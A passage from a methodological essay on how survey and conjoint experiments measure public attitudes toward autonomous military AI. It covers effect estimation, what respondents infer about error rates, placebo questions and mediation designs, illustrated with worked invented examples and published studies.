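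Adjusting the mix afterward makes the estimate less precise. If half of the profiles in a study describe strikes and the target share is one in ten, each locating profile gets a weight of 1.8 and each strike profile a weight of 0.2. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, then falls from 4,700 profiles to about 2,870. Drawing strikes one time in ten from the start avoids this loss but leaves only 470 strike profiles for estimating the effect that is probably of most interest. For a study of autonomy, I would keep the even draw because it estimates the interaction better.

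 Even with a realistic mix, the AMCE measures preferences with everything else equal, because the formula applies the same p(z) to both autonomy levels.

### Trading autonomy against errors

An effect on support is hard to interpret alone, and it helps to convert it into something people would accept in exchange. Suppose that in the full invented design, the AMCE of acting alone rather than needing approval is −0.12, and that each wrongful identification fewer per 100 adds 0.008 to support. The improvement that would offset the loss of human approval is:

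0.12 / 0.008 = 15 fewer wrongful identifications per 100

On average, a system that acts alone and is wrong 5 times in 100 would get the same support as one that needs approval and is wrong 20 times in 100. Every profile states the error rate, so the −0.12 is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of autonomy with the error rate held fixed.

This calculation assumes that each error avoided is worth the same. People might care more about cutting errors from 10 to 2 per 100 than from 20 to 12. Researchers can check this by giving each error rate its own indicator variable instead of fitting a straight line. They should also avoid extrapolating beyond the error rates that respondents saw. The invented design covers a range of 18 errors per 100, so it can support an estimated trade-off of 15 errors per 100 but not one of 25.

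The calculation also assumes that errors matter equally at every autonomy level. They might matter more when no officer can catch them, or less to people who reject the system whatever its record. The effect of errors may also differ by mission. Suppose that each error avoided adds 0.004 to support when the system locates targets and 0.012 when it carries out strikes, which averages 0.008. With the autonomy effects from the first example, it would take 10 fewer errors to offset autonomy in locating targets and almost 17 fewer in strikes, so the overall figure of 15 is not accurate for either mission.

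A trade-off rate calculated from averages doesn't necessarily describe any particular person. Some respondents may give up human approval for a small gain in accuracy, while others would not give it up for any gain. The rate can't show how many people are in each group.

The rate is also less certain than it looks, because it is one estimate divided by another. To test whether 15 is plausible, researchers can add 15 times the accuracy effect to the autonomy effect and check whether the sum differs from zero. This sum is a linear contrast, so the regression methods that Molitor and colleagues describe can test it with the usual clustered standard errors. Repeating the test for other values gives a confidence interval. With 470 respondents, the standard errors would be about 0.018 for the autonomy effect and 0.001 for the accuracy effect, even before clustering. The interval would run from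 about 10 to 22 errors, and its upper end is outside the range the design covers.

Even so, a trade-off rate does not depend on the range of levels shown, whereas a ranking of attributes does. In the full design, errors have a maximum effect of 18 × 0.008 = 0.144, which is more than the effect of autonomy. With error rates of only 2 and 10, the maximum would be 8 × 0.008 = 0.064, but the trade-off rate would be the same. Careless answers also distort the trade-off rate less than they distort the separate effects, provided that they shrink both effects by the same proportion.

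### Comparing groups of respondents

Researchers often want to know whether some groups object to autonomy more than others, and the usual approach is to calculate an AMCE for each group. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that comparing these AMCEs can be misleading, because the result depends on the reference level. Suppose that veterans and other respondents have these marginal means:

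| Group | Human approves each action | Human can veto | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Others | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With human approval as the reference level, the effect of acting alone is −0.20 among veterans and −0.15 among others, so veterans seem more hostile to autonomy. With the veto as the reference level, the effects are −0.10 and −0.20, so veterans seem less hostile. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how much each group supports autonomous systems. The last column shows that support directly, and it is 10 points higher among veterans.

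Equal AMCEs can also be misleading, because groups with the same AMCE can have different levels of support. If support falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in one group and from 0.40 to 0.30 in another, both have an AMCE of −0.10, but only in the first group would most people accept the autonomous system.

Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' marginal means and using an omnibus F-test to check whether their preferences differ at all. For the F-test, researchers fit one regression in which every attribute has the same effect in both groups and another in which the effects can differ, then check whether the second fits better than chance would explain. Comparing levels of support requires ratings or yes-or-no answers, because in a forced choice the average profile wins half the time in every group.

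Comparing many groups also increases the risk of false findings. The full invented design has eight effects to estimate, not counting the reference levels. Comparing these effects by sex, age, party, education and military service would take at least 40 tests, and about two would be significant at the 5% level even if no groups differed.

Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, compare ways of dealing with this problem. They note that the F-test can produce too many false positives when a study has many attributes and few respondents. One remedy is to correct for the number of significance tests. They cite simulations in which Liu and Shiraito compared three such corrections. Liu and Shiraito recommended adaptive shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward zero, as the default when researchers know little in advance about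 which effects exist. Other methods assume that most interactions are zero and search for the few that aren't.

Wang, Johnson and colleagues also propose their own method. They train a neural network to predict respondents' choices, then use its predictions on held-out data to compare profiles with and without a given level. They can isolate one group's interaction by repeating the comparison without that group. They report that the method reliably detects real interactions and produces few false positives, provided that only a limited number of factors affect people's decisions. This assumption may be hard to justify for weapons, where the mission could change how people think about autonomy, errors and the target at once.

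Their method also covers context variables, which are the same for both profiles in a pair. Mission would be one if both systems in each pair had the same mission, as they might in some versions of the invented design. Researchers could not then use a forced choice to learn whether people prefer locating targets to striking them, because respondents must choose one system in every pair, whatever the mission. They could still learn whether autonomy matters more in strikes than in locating targets.

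### Averages and majorities

An AMCE can be positive even if the attribute lowers support among most people. Suppose that letting a system act alone lowers support by 0.10 among 60% of people and raises it by 0.40 among the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.40 = +0.10, but concluding that the public prefers autonomous systems would be wrong for 60% of people.

In 2022, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik used this property to criticize how researchers interpret conjoint experiments. The AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. They showed that when all profiles are equally likely, the AMCE works like a Borda count, a voting rule in which people rank all the options and each option earns points based on its rank.

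Intensity here means the weight a person gives autonomy relative to the other rows in the table. In the opening example of eight guns, someone who cares most about human approval would rank the four guns with an officer first to fourth and the four that fire on their own fifth to eighth. The two groups' average ranks would be 2.5 and 6.5, and in forced choices between randomly drawn guns this person's autonomy effect would be −0.5. Someone who uses approval only to break ties, after considering the target and the error rate, would have average ranks of 4 and 5 and an effect of −0.125. A person can feel strongly about autonomy and still have a small effect if the other rows matter even more to them.

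Bansak and three co-authors replied in 2023 that combining direction and intensity is useful for studying elections. If the profiles and respondents resemble the real candidates and voters, the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, whatever form the voters' preferences take. In their example, most voters might be right-handed and prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but this preference would decide almost no votes, so the AMCE would rightly be close to zero. They agreed that a positive AMCE doesn't show that a majority prefers the attribute, or that it makes a candidate more likely to win.

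So the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which quantity matters. For AI autonomy, the right quantity depends on the decision being made. If a defense ministry wants to know how removing human approval would change average support across a set of planned systems, the AMCE is the right measure. If legislators or voters in a referendum are deciding whether to require human approval in general, the share of people who favor the requirement matters more. In the example, that share could be 60% even though the AMCE shows that requiring approval lowers average support.

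A conjoint experiment of ordinary size can't estimate this share well. If a respondent judges five systems that need approval and five that act alone, the standard error of that person's effect is about 0.32, three times the size of the effect among the majority in the example, which is too imprecise to classify the respondent. Bansak and his co-authors suggest that researchers who want to know how many people prefer an attribute could ask them directly. For autonomy, the question would need to state the error rate, or some respondents would again base their answers on accuracy.

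## What respondents assume when a system is called autonomous

Randomizing a sentence such as "The drone acts on its own" doesn't guarantee information equivalence, because respondents may infer things it doesn't state. One person may picture a newer drone, and another may picture an army that cares less about civilians.

### Information equivalence and instrumental variables

Dafoe and colleagues express the problem with four quantities. Z is the text that researchers vary. It equals 1 if the vignette describes an autonomous system and 0 if it describes one that needs approval. D is what a respondent believes about the system's autonomy, B is what the respondent believes about the background of the scenario, and Y is the answer. Information equivalence holds if every respondent would have the same background beliefs after reading either version:

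B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Researchers can't check this person by person, because anyone who reads both versions has already read the first when they reach the second. But they can check whether the two randomly formed groups have the same background beliefs on average, as they should if the condition holds.

Economists make a similar assumption when they use an instrumental variable, which is something haphazard that pushes people toward a treatment. Suppose they use a draft lottery to study whether military service lowers later earnings. Comparing men with lucky and unlucky numbers works only if the number affects earnings solely through service, a requirement called the exclusion restriction. If some men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, the comparison would mix the effect of service with the effect of a degree. The lottery also has to send some men into the army, or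 the comparison can't measure the effect of service.

The text in a survey experiment is meant to change whether respondents believe the system is autonomous, much as a draft lottery number changes whether someone serves in the military. The text can also change respondents' background beliefs, just as a lottery number can affect whether someone gets a college degree. Differences in their answers may then reflect those background beliefs as well as the belief about autonomy.

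When the restriction fails, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose support falls by 0.8 points for each wrongful identification people expect per 100, as in the earlier trade-off example. If a public dislikes autonomy by 4 points and expects 10 extra errors per 100 from autonomous systems, its support will fall by 4 + 8 = 12 points. Support will also fall by 16 − 4 = 12 points in a public that likes autonomy by 4 points but expects 20 extra errors per 100. The survey results would be identical, although the two publics disagree about whether autonomy is good.

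Political scientists had paid little attention to this problem. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed experiments that used scenarios and found that researchers showed any awareness of it in only 14% of them.

### Why sensible readers fill in the gaps

Violations can occur even when respondents reason carefully. Dafoe and colleagues assume a "realistic Bayesian", who knows roughly which features go together in the real world and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a person will draw conclusions from almost any new fact.

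Take someone who believes that enemies jam radio signals in 20% of conflicts. This person also believes that commanders send autonomous drones in 60% of the conflicts with jamming, because a remote-controlled drone would lose its link to the pilot, and in 10% of the others. On reading that the commander sent an autonomous drone, the person should put the probability of jamming at:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

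If the commander had sent a remote-controlled drone, the answer would be 10%. The scenario never mentioned jamming, and the respondent made no mistake by inferring it from the type of drone, but the two groups are judging the decision under different battlefield conditions.

*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) makes a similar point about drones in general. Earlier research found that people are more willing to support fighting when weapons put no soldiers at risk. The article argues that this effect may be overstated, because leaders may choose drones for the conflicts most dangerous for ground troops.

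A realistic Bayesian who reads that a system is autonomous would use real-world patterns to fill in details the scenario leaves out, unless those details seemed unrelated to autonomy. Respondents who rely on stereotypes would also fill in details, but perhaps from films.

Jamming is a background feature in the strict sense, because a drone's autonomy doesn't cause the enemy to jam radios. But removing the officer who checks the targets may change how many mistakes occur, so errors are partly a consequence of autonomy. Researchers need to hold respondents' beliefs about errors fixed only if they want to measure preferences about autonomy with everything else equal.

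For some purposes, these assumptions are not a problem. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), an early draft of the same work, distinguishes the effect of having an attribute from the effect of being described as having it. A campaign group that wants to know how people react to the phrase "autonomous weapon" in a headline is interested in the effect of the description, which includes all the conclusions readers draw from the phrase.

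### The 2022 drone experiment

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, measured how much assumptions about errors matter for one weapon. In June 2022, they recruited 999 American adults through the online platform Prolific and described a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could strike it with either of two drones. A human pilot would control one remotely and choose its target. A computer program would control the other and, once activated, choose the target without further human input. Respondents learned that either strike might kill civilians by mistake, then said which drone they preferred. Those who answered "neither" had to pick one.

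Because the same commander could use either drone on the same village, respondents couldn't infer the kind of conflict from the choice of weapon. They could still make assumptions about the drones, and the researchers varied what they said about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The control group read nothing about the size of the risk. Three other groups read that, according to data from previous operations, the risk was the same for both drones, slightly lower for the autonomous one, or much lower for the autonomous one. A fifth group read that the risk was the same and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings.

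| Stated risk | Odds of preferring the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% |
| Equal | 2.01 times | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | 10.24 times | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.24 times (not significant) | about 66% |

The 7% comes from the article, and the other shares follow from its odds ratios. Odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of about 0.075.

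The doubling at equal risk is fragile. It rests on about 26 people out of 202, compared with 15 out of 216 in the control group, and it did not hold up when the researchers excluded people who misremembered the stated risk or weighted the sample to resemble the population. The jump between the second and third rows is far too large to raise the same doubts.

A separate sample of 300 Americans saw the control version, which didn't state the risk of misidentification, and guessed it for each drone. Their average guesses were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who expected a smaller gap, or expected the autonomous drone to do better, were more likely to prefer the autonomous drone. Each percentage point in its favor was associated with about 3.6% higher odds of preferring it, so closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about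 1.9, which is close to the doubling in the main experiment. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, and people who already disliked the autonomous drone may have guessed a high risk because they disliked it.

Much of the aversion therefore depends on errors. Correcting the assumption that the autonomous drone makes more mistakes changed the preference of only about 6 people in 100, while making it slightly safer than the pilot changed the preference of almost half. Most people seem willing to give up the pilot for fewer civilian deaths, but this doesn't show that they preferred the pilot only because they expected fewer deaths. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later found similar responses to risk information in four countries.

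### What is left at equal risk

When the stated risks were equal, about 87% still chose the pilot. This reflects dislike of autonomy itself only if respondents believed the figures and assumed no other relevant difference between the drones.

The forced choice also makes the remaining preference for the pilot look firmer than it may be, because it counts someone who slightly favors the pilot the same as someone who would never let a program kill. Many of the preferences must have been slight, since a small difference in risk turned a large majority for the pilot into a majority for the program. About a third of respondents still chose the pilot when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. Some may hold a firm principle, and others may not have believed the figures.

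Disbelief in the stated risks probably can't explain most of the remainder, though. Suppose people averaged the stated figures with their own guesses of 55% and 37%. Those told that the risks were equal would still expect the autonomous drone to be 9 points worse. But those told that it was slightly safer would also expect it to be worse, so they should have kept choosing the pilot, and most of them didn't. The check on whether people had read the figures doesn't show whether they believed them, because it asked what risk the scenario had stated.

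An assumption about effectiveness is harder to rule out, because the risk figures covered civilians and not the chance of destroying the camp. In another survey, 1,037 Americans compared the two drones on several qualities. Among the roughly 160 who had read the control version and rated the drones before choosing, those who expected the autonomous drone to better achieve the mission's objectives were more likely to prefer it. A respondent in the equal-risk group could have accepted the stated risk and still chosen the pilot because they believed a pilot would find the camp more reliably. The researchers could have tested this by stating a success rate for both drones.

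Accountability seems less important. Adding that officers would be held accountable made no significant difference to the choice (odds ratio 1.22, p = 0.48), but in the survey of 1,037 people, the same statement also failed to change beliefs about accountability, so this result can't show whether accountability matters. Most respondents thought it harder to assign legal accountability (57%) or moral responsibility (55%) for civilians killed by the autonomous drone. Respondents' beliefs and written explanations provide better evidence. Those who saw a larger gap in accountability were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone, and only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

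Some respondents objected in principle. One wrote that killing by drone "needs to be done by human hands". In the survey, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, and these respondents were more likely to choose the pilot. However, they may have judged the program less ethical because they assumed it was more likely to kill the wrong people.

The researchers also looked for concern about human dignity, specifically that a machine treats its victims as mere objects. A month after the main experiment, they asked 836 of the original respondents whether terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution would violate a prisoner's dignity. People who scored higher on this measure were more likely to have chosen the pilot, but not in the groups where the pilot posed a higher risk. In the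 other survey, 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of dignity. People may object to automated killing without thinking about dignity.

The remainder probably includes some dislike of autonomy, mild in many people and strong in a few. How much is unclear because the design did not hold beliefs about effectiveness constant. Mediation designs, which try to divide an effect among the beliefs that produce it, usually need assumptions at least as strong as information equivalence.

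### Minds, feelings and blame

Even respondents who know everything about a drone's performance could differ in what kind of thing they think it is. In the nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they see machines as lacking a complete mind. Someone with this view could accept that two drones are equally accurate and still object to the one that lets a program decide. To tell whether they dislike autonomy itself or object because the machine lacks a complete mind, a researcher would need to know whether they would accept an autonomous machine that had one.

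Calling a machine autonomous can also change how much of a mind people see in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 Americans read one of two descriptions. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and one day it dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until it had a new calculation to perform. Although the descriptions were about independence rather than feelings, the autonomous version raised ratings of Corion's sentience, meaning its capacity to sense and feel, by about 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and ratings of its mind by about 28 points.

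In two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, the researchers also stated whether Corion could sense and feel. This reduced the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience from 1.3 standard deviations to about 0.25, but did not eliminate it. Describing Corion as autonomous also made people see AI in general as somewhat more harmful, but had no detectable effect on their support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

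Corion had goals and something like curiosity, which a drone that fires without an officer's approval need not have. A sentence about approval would probably make people imagine much less of a mind than Corion's description did. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A description that suggests a mind could weaken objections if people object to machines because they lack minds, or strengthen them if people fear machines that have minds.

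Making a system sound advanced can also change how much people blame it. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) reports research led by Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, in which people held military robots more responsible for identical civilian deaths when the description made the robots sound more advanced. If an "autonomous" drone also sounds more advanced than the alternative, the comparison mixes the effect of autonomy with the effect of seeming advanced.

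### Three remedies and how well they worked

Dafoe and colleagues tested several ways to keep background beliefs fixed. In July 2015, 3,080 Americans read about a country that would soon have its first nuclear bomb and was either a democracy or not. They said whether they would support using force against it and answered questions about ten of its other characteristics, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. When the scenario gave no further details, all ten beliefs differed between the two groups, in line with real-world patterns. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States.

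The easiest remedy is to ask people to think in general terms. Some respondents read that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news, but their background beliefs were about as unequal as everyone else's. This makes sense if people rely on general knowledge about democracies rather than on a particular example. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, also questions the common view that adding context to a scenario reduces researchers' control.

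Stating background facts worked better, but mainly for the facts stated. When the scenario described the country's trade, alliances and military strength, the gaps in beliefs about trade, alliances and the closely related topics of investment and joint military exercises shrank but almost never disappeared. Beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil reserves still differed clearly. Conjoint experiments are a more elaborate version of this remedy, so adding a row for the error rate should largely equalize beliefs about errors but have little effect on beliefs about jamming.

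Stating a fact in a vignette can also widen the differences in what respondents assume. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a scenario set in the Middle East, where the link between religion and democracy is stronger than in the world as a whole, so naming the region would widen the gap in beliefs about religion. Stating an error rate might cause a similar problem. People who expect autonomous drones to make more mistakes than pilots, and then read that this one makes no more than a pilot does, may conclude that it is unusually advanced or that the pilots are unusually bad.

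The most successful remedy was to describe a chance event that had determined the attribute, which Dafoe and colleagues call an embedded natural experiment. In their scenario, an army officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either died and the army took power, or survived with a shoulder wound and the country stayed democratic. Because the country was the same until the shooting, readers had little reason to think that its religion or wealth depended on the outcome. Most of the gaps in belief were much smaller than under the other designs. Even beliefs about trade and alliances were more equal than when the scenario stated those facts.

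Even so, the main finding barely changed. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, and the estimated effect was slightly larger with the assassination attempt. Unequal background beliefs make a result uncertain but not necessarily wrong.

Chance events can also affect respondents in unintended ways. People may sympathize with a president who has survived a shooting, and that sympathy has nothing to do with democracy. Dafoe and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and they got a similar estimate. In a separate experiment on childcare, respondents read that their employer gave out free day-care places by lottery and that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still differed somewhat in their other beliefs about the employer. Winners may have assumed that there were many places, and losers that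 the lottery was a publicity stunt. Stating the odds might have prevented this.

For AI autonomy, researchers could describe an army that buys identical drones for a trial and draws lots to decide which half must wait for an officer's approval and which half act alone. Respondents would then have little reason to assume that the two halves differ in manufacturer, enemy or mission. They could still assume different error rates, because errors may depend on whether an officer checks the targets, so the scenario would have to state those rates too. Some people might also object to an army drawing lots over lethal weapons, and their answers would be poor evidence of how they view autonomy in ordinary use.

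### Placebo questions

Researchers can test any of these remedies with placebo questions, which ask about beliefs that the varied text should not change. If the answers differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, information equivalence has failed.

In the terms of the 2015 draft, a good placebo question must be valid and powerful. It is valid if the attribute under study couldn't affect what the question asks about. It is powerful if a failure would show up in the answers, so it must ask about a belief that people connect with the attribute and that influences their support. These aims often conflict. A country's population was a fairly valid placebo for democracy but a weak one, because democracies are not much larger or smaller than other countries. Trade with the United States was more powerful but less valid, since becoming a democracy might increase trade. In the final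 study, Dafoe and colleagues reduced this problem by asking what the country had been like ten years earlier.

For an autonomous drone, asking whether the enemy was jamming radio signals before the operation would do well on both counts. A question about errors is not a valid placebo, for the reason given above, but when the scenario states the error rate, it shows whether people believed the figure.

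Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking placebo questions after the main question, since a question about jamming could make respondents think of it. In a 2014 pilot study, they varied the order and detected no effect on answers to the main question.

A placebo test can easily miss a real difference in a small sample. If 200 people in each group guess an error rate and their guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2.5 points. The test then has only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. Reporting the size of the gap and its margin of error is better than reporting only that the groups did not differ significantly.

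In the drone experiment, the guesses of 55% and 37% came from people who were told nothing about the size of the risk. Asking the equal-risk group to guess the true risk for each drone would show how much of that 18-point gap remains when people are told the risks are equal.

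## Separating dislike of autonomy from beliefs about its errors

Researchers designing an experiment on autonomous systems have to decide whether to tell respondents the error rate. Stating it keeps most of their assumptions about errors out of the measured effect, but those assumptions can be part of how autonomy affects support. If people oppose an autonomous weapon because they expect it to hit the wrong targets, autonomy reduces support partly through that expectation, and an experiment that always states the error rate can't detect this.

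Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, suggest considering what people would know in the situation the experiment imitates. Many American cities leave candidates' parties off the ballot in mayoral elections, so profiles that list the party give respondents information some voters wouldn't have. Similarly, someone who reads about a new weapon in the news probably won't learn its error rate.

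### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose an experiment on military systems produced the invented figures below. The middle columns give the share of respondents who would allow each system when its profile states the error rate. The last column comes from other respondents, who saw no error rate and had to guess it.

| | Support, low error rate | Support, high error rate | Share who expect the high rate |
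|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves each action | 0.70 | 0.50 | 40% |
| System acts alone | 0.62 | 0.26 | 70% |

The controlled direct effect of autonomy, with the error rate held fixed, is −0.08 at the low rate and −0.24 at the high rate. If the software draws both rates equally often, the AMCE is their average, −0.16.

The total effect is the change in support when respondents make their own assumptions about errors. Assume for now that people who expect many errors have the same tastes as everyone else. Support without a stated error rate would then be:

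Human approves each action: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.620

System acts alone: 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.368

The total effect is −0.252, which is more than one and a half times the AMCE. To divide it into parts, researchers have to work out support for a system that nobody has described to respondents, one that acts alone but that people expect to make errors only as often as a human-approved system:

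0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.476

Support falls from 0.620 to 0.476 when autonomy changes but expected errors stay the same, so the natural direct effect is −0.144. It falls further to 0.368 when only the expected errors then change, so the indirect effect is −0.108. Beliefs about errors therefore account for about 43% of the total drop in support in this imaginary public.

Natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for a single person. Someone might expect few errors from a human-approved system and many from an autonomous one, and mind autonomy only when errors are frequent. If researchers tell this person in a survey that both systems make many errors, the person will prefer human approval, so autonomy has a controlled direct effect at the high error rate. The natural direct effect is zero, because autonomy makes no difference to this person at the low error rate they expect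 with human approval. Aklin and colleagues give a similar example about voters, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The division also depends on the order of the steps. If expected errors change first, support for the human-approved system falls from 0.620 to 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.560, and autonomy then lowers it to 0.368. The indirect effect is now −0.060 and the direct effect −0.192. The order matters because a high error rate lowers support for an autonomous system by 36 points and for a human-approved one by only 20. Neither order is the correct one. Aklin and colleagues report the average over both, which here would be −0.168 for the direct effect and −0.084 for the indirect effect.

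### Why subtraction can mislead

Researchers who have no data on what people expect sometimes take a shortcut. They run the experiment with and without the extra feature and treat the difference as the indirect effect. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, call this difference the eliminated effect, since it is the part of the total effect that goes away when researchers state the other feature. In the invented data it is:

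−0.252 − (−0.16) = −0.092

This differs from the indirect effect in either order and from the average of the two. The −0.16 weights the two error rates equally because the software drew them equally often, while the natural direct effect weights them 60 to 40, the split people expect from human-approved systems.

The discrepancy is small here, but it could be larger. If every profile had stated the low error rate, the eliminated effect would be −0.172, and beliefs about errors would seem to explain more than two-thirds of the total. If every profile had stated the high rate, the eliminated effect would be −0.012, and the same beliefs in the same public would seem to explain almost none of the total.

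The eliminated effect can be nonzero even when autonomy doesn't change expected errors. Suppose 70% of people expected the high rate from both kinds of system. The total effect would be 0.3 × (−0.08) + 0.7 × (−0.24) = −0.192, and subtracting the AMCE (−0.16) would leave −0.032, even though the indirect effect would be zero.

The problem is the interaction between autonomy and errors. If autonomy lowered each person's support by the same amount at both error rates, subtraction would give the right answer. But that is a strong assumption, because people plausibly mind autonomy more in a system that makes many mistakes. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't identify indirect effects by itself, but they still consider the eliminated effect informative because an interaction also helps explain why a feature matters.

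The distinction still matters for some practical purposes. If people wrongly believe autonomous systems make more errors than human-approved ones, correcting that belief should narrow the gap in support. If they already expect both to make the same number of errors, there is no such belief to correct, though the gap might still narrow if both kinds of system became more accurate.

### Asking a separate sample to guess

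Aklin and colleagues propose an additional experiment to measure what error rate people expect when they aren't given one. They randomly divide respondents into three groups. Applied to autonomy, the first group would judge profiles that vary in both autonomy level and error rate. The second would see profiles without an error rate and guess the rate, but would not say whether they supported the system. The third group, which is optional, would see profiles without an error rate and say only whether they supported the system. Because the people who guess the error rate don't also judge the system, guessing can't lead anyone to give errors more weight in that judgment.

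Researchers then do the arithmetic of the invented example separately for each kind of respondent:

A(a, b) = Σ S(a, m, x) × P(m | b, x) × P(x)

S(a, m, x) is support for a system with autonomy level a and stated error rate m among respondents with characteristics x, such as age and party. P(m | b, x) is the share of those respondents who expect error rate m from a system with autonomy level b, and P(x) is their share of the sample. The sum runs over all error rates and kinds of respondent. A is ordinary support without a stated error rate when a and b are the same, and support for the kind of hypothetical system that scored 0.476 when they differ. A full analysis also averages over the other attributes, which creates too many combinations to tabulate, so Aklin and colleagues predict S and P with random forests, a machine-learning method, and add corrections for errors in either set of predictions.

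Random assignment satisfies three of the five assumptions the method needs. The more demanding of the other two is principal ignorability, the assumption that, among respondents with the same measured characteristics, people's expectations about errors are unrelated to how they would judge a system if they knew its autonomy and error rate.

People who expect few errors from either system, or many from both, contribute nothing to the indirect effect, because autonomy doesn't change their expectations. If nobody expects more errors from the human-approved system, the remaining 30% in the invented data must expect many errors only from the autonomous one. They contribute 0.3 × (−0.36) = −0.108, assuming they react to errors like everyone else. But people who worry about machines making mistakes may be more likely to expect mistakes and may also react more strongly to them. If a high error rate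 lowered support for an autonomous system among the 30% by 50 points rather than 36, the true indirect effect would be −0.15. Measuring characteristics that predict people's expectations, such as trust in technology, would make this assumption easier to defend.

The other assumption, the manipulation exclusion restriction, is that reading about a high error rate affects people the same way as assuming one. It fails if the extra row draws attention to errors that respondents would otherwise have thought about only vaguely. This assumption, too, is doubtful if respondents don't believe the stated rate.

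Researchers can use the optional group as a partial check. In the invented example, its members should support the two systems at rates close to 0.620 and 0.368. A clear gap would mean one of the assumptions has failed or the predictions are poor. A close match is reassuring but not conclusive, since errors can cancel.

### What the design found about candidates

Aklin and colleagues tried their design on an experiment about mayoral candidates that Kirkland and Coppock published in 2018. The candidate's party played the role of the error rate. In fall 2025, about 4,500 people recruited through Prolific each completed five tasks.

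Respondents in the guessing group guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 55% of Hispanic, 45% of Asian and 30% of white candidates. Race therefore had strong indirect effects. Democratic respondents favored nonwhite candidates because they expected them to be Democrats, and Republican respondents penalized them for the same reason. The direct effects of race were much smaller, though a few were statistically significant.

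Political experience is the more instructive case. In the 2018 results, experience had appeared to matter more when profiles left out the candidate's party, which is an eliminated effect. Because of this pattern, the researchers predicted, before collecting their own data, that experience worked partly through beliefs about party. But respondents in both parties favored experienced candidates, and nearly all of this was a direct effect. Even specialists in this problem had overestimated the indirect effect by inferring it from the eliminated effect.

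Occupation had both kinds of effect. Democrats penalized police officers relative to educators, partly because they thought officers were less likely to be Democrats. Part of the penalty remained when beliefs about party were held constant. Autonomy might show the same pattern if people dislike it in itself and also expect it to cause errors.

In this check, the predicted support among Democratic respondents was too low for white candidates and too high for Black ones, so the method probably overstated the indirect effect of race. When Aklin and colleagues used the size of such gaps to adjust their estimates, the indirect effects of race shrank but generally remained significant.

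Researchers could apply this to AI by building on existing conjoint experiments. Aklin and colleagues note that a guessing sample can supplement such an experiment if its members resemble the original respondents or the analysis can adjust for the differences. The study of American job seekers by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt looks like a good candidate because its profiles already varied both the AI's role and the error rate. The 2022 drone experiment would be harder to supplement. A separate sample guessed the risks, but the main groups learned only how the two drones compared, so the experiment didn't measure support at each level of risk.

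Even a successful application would not isolate dislike of autonomy, because the direct part would still include the effects of beliefs about things other than errors, such as whether an enemy could hack the system. Researchers could combine two beliefs into one feature, with levels such as "few errors, hard to hack", and have the guessing group choose among the combinations. But each added belief multiplies the number of levels, so this soon becomes impractical.

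### A dispute over the same comparison

Political scientists recently disagreed about a similar experiment, which examined why Americans are less willing to attack a country described as a democracy. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that the word leads people to presume the country is mostly white, and that this presumption explains much of their reluctance. In this comparison, democracy corresponds to an AI system's autonomy, and the country's racial makeup corresponds to the system's error rate.

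*Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2025) reanalyzed data from an experiment that was run with and without information about race. Calling the country a democracy lowered support for strikes by 0.31 on the survey's scale when the scenario didn't mention race, and by 0.25 when it did. The difference of 0.06 was far from significant (p = 0.74).

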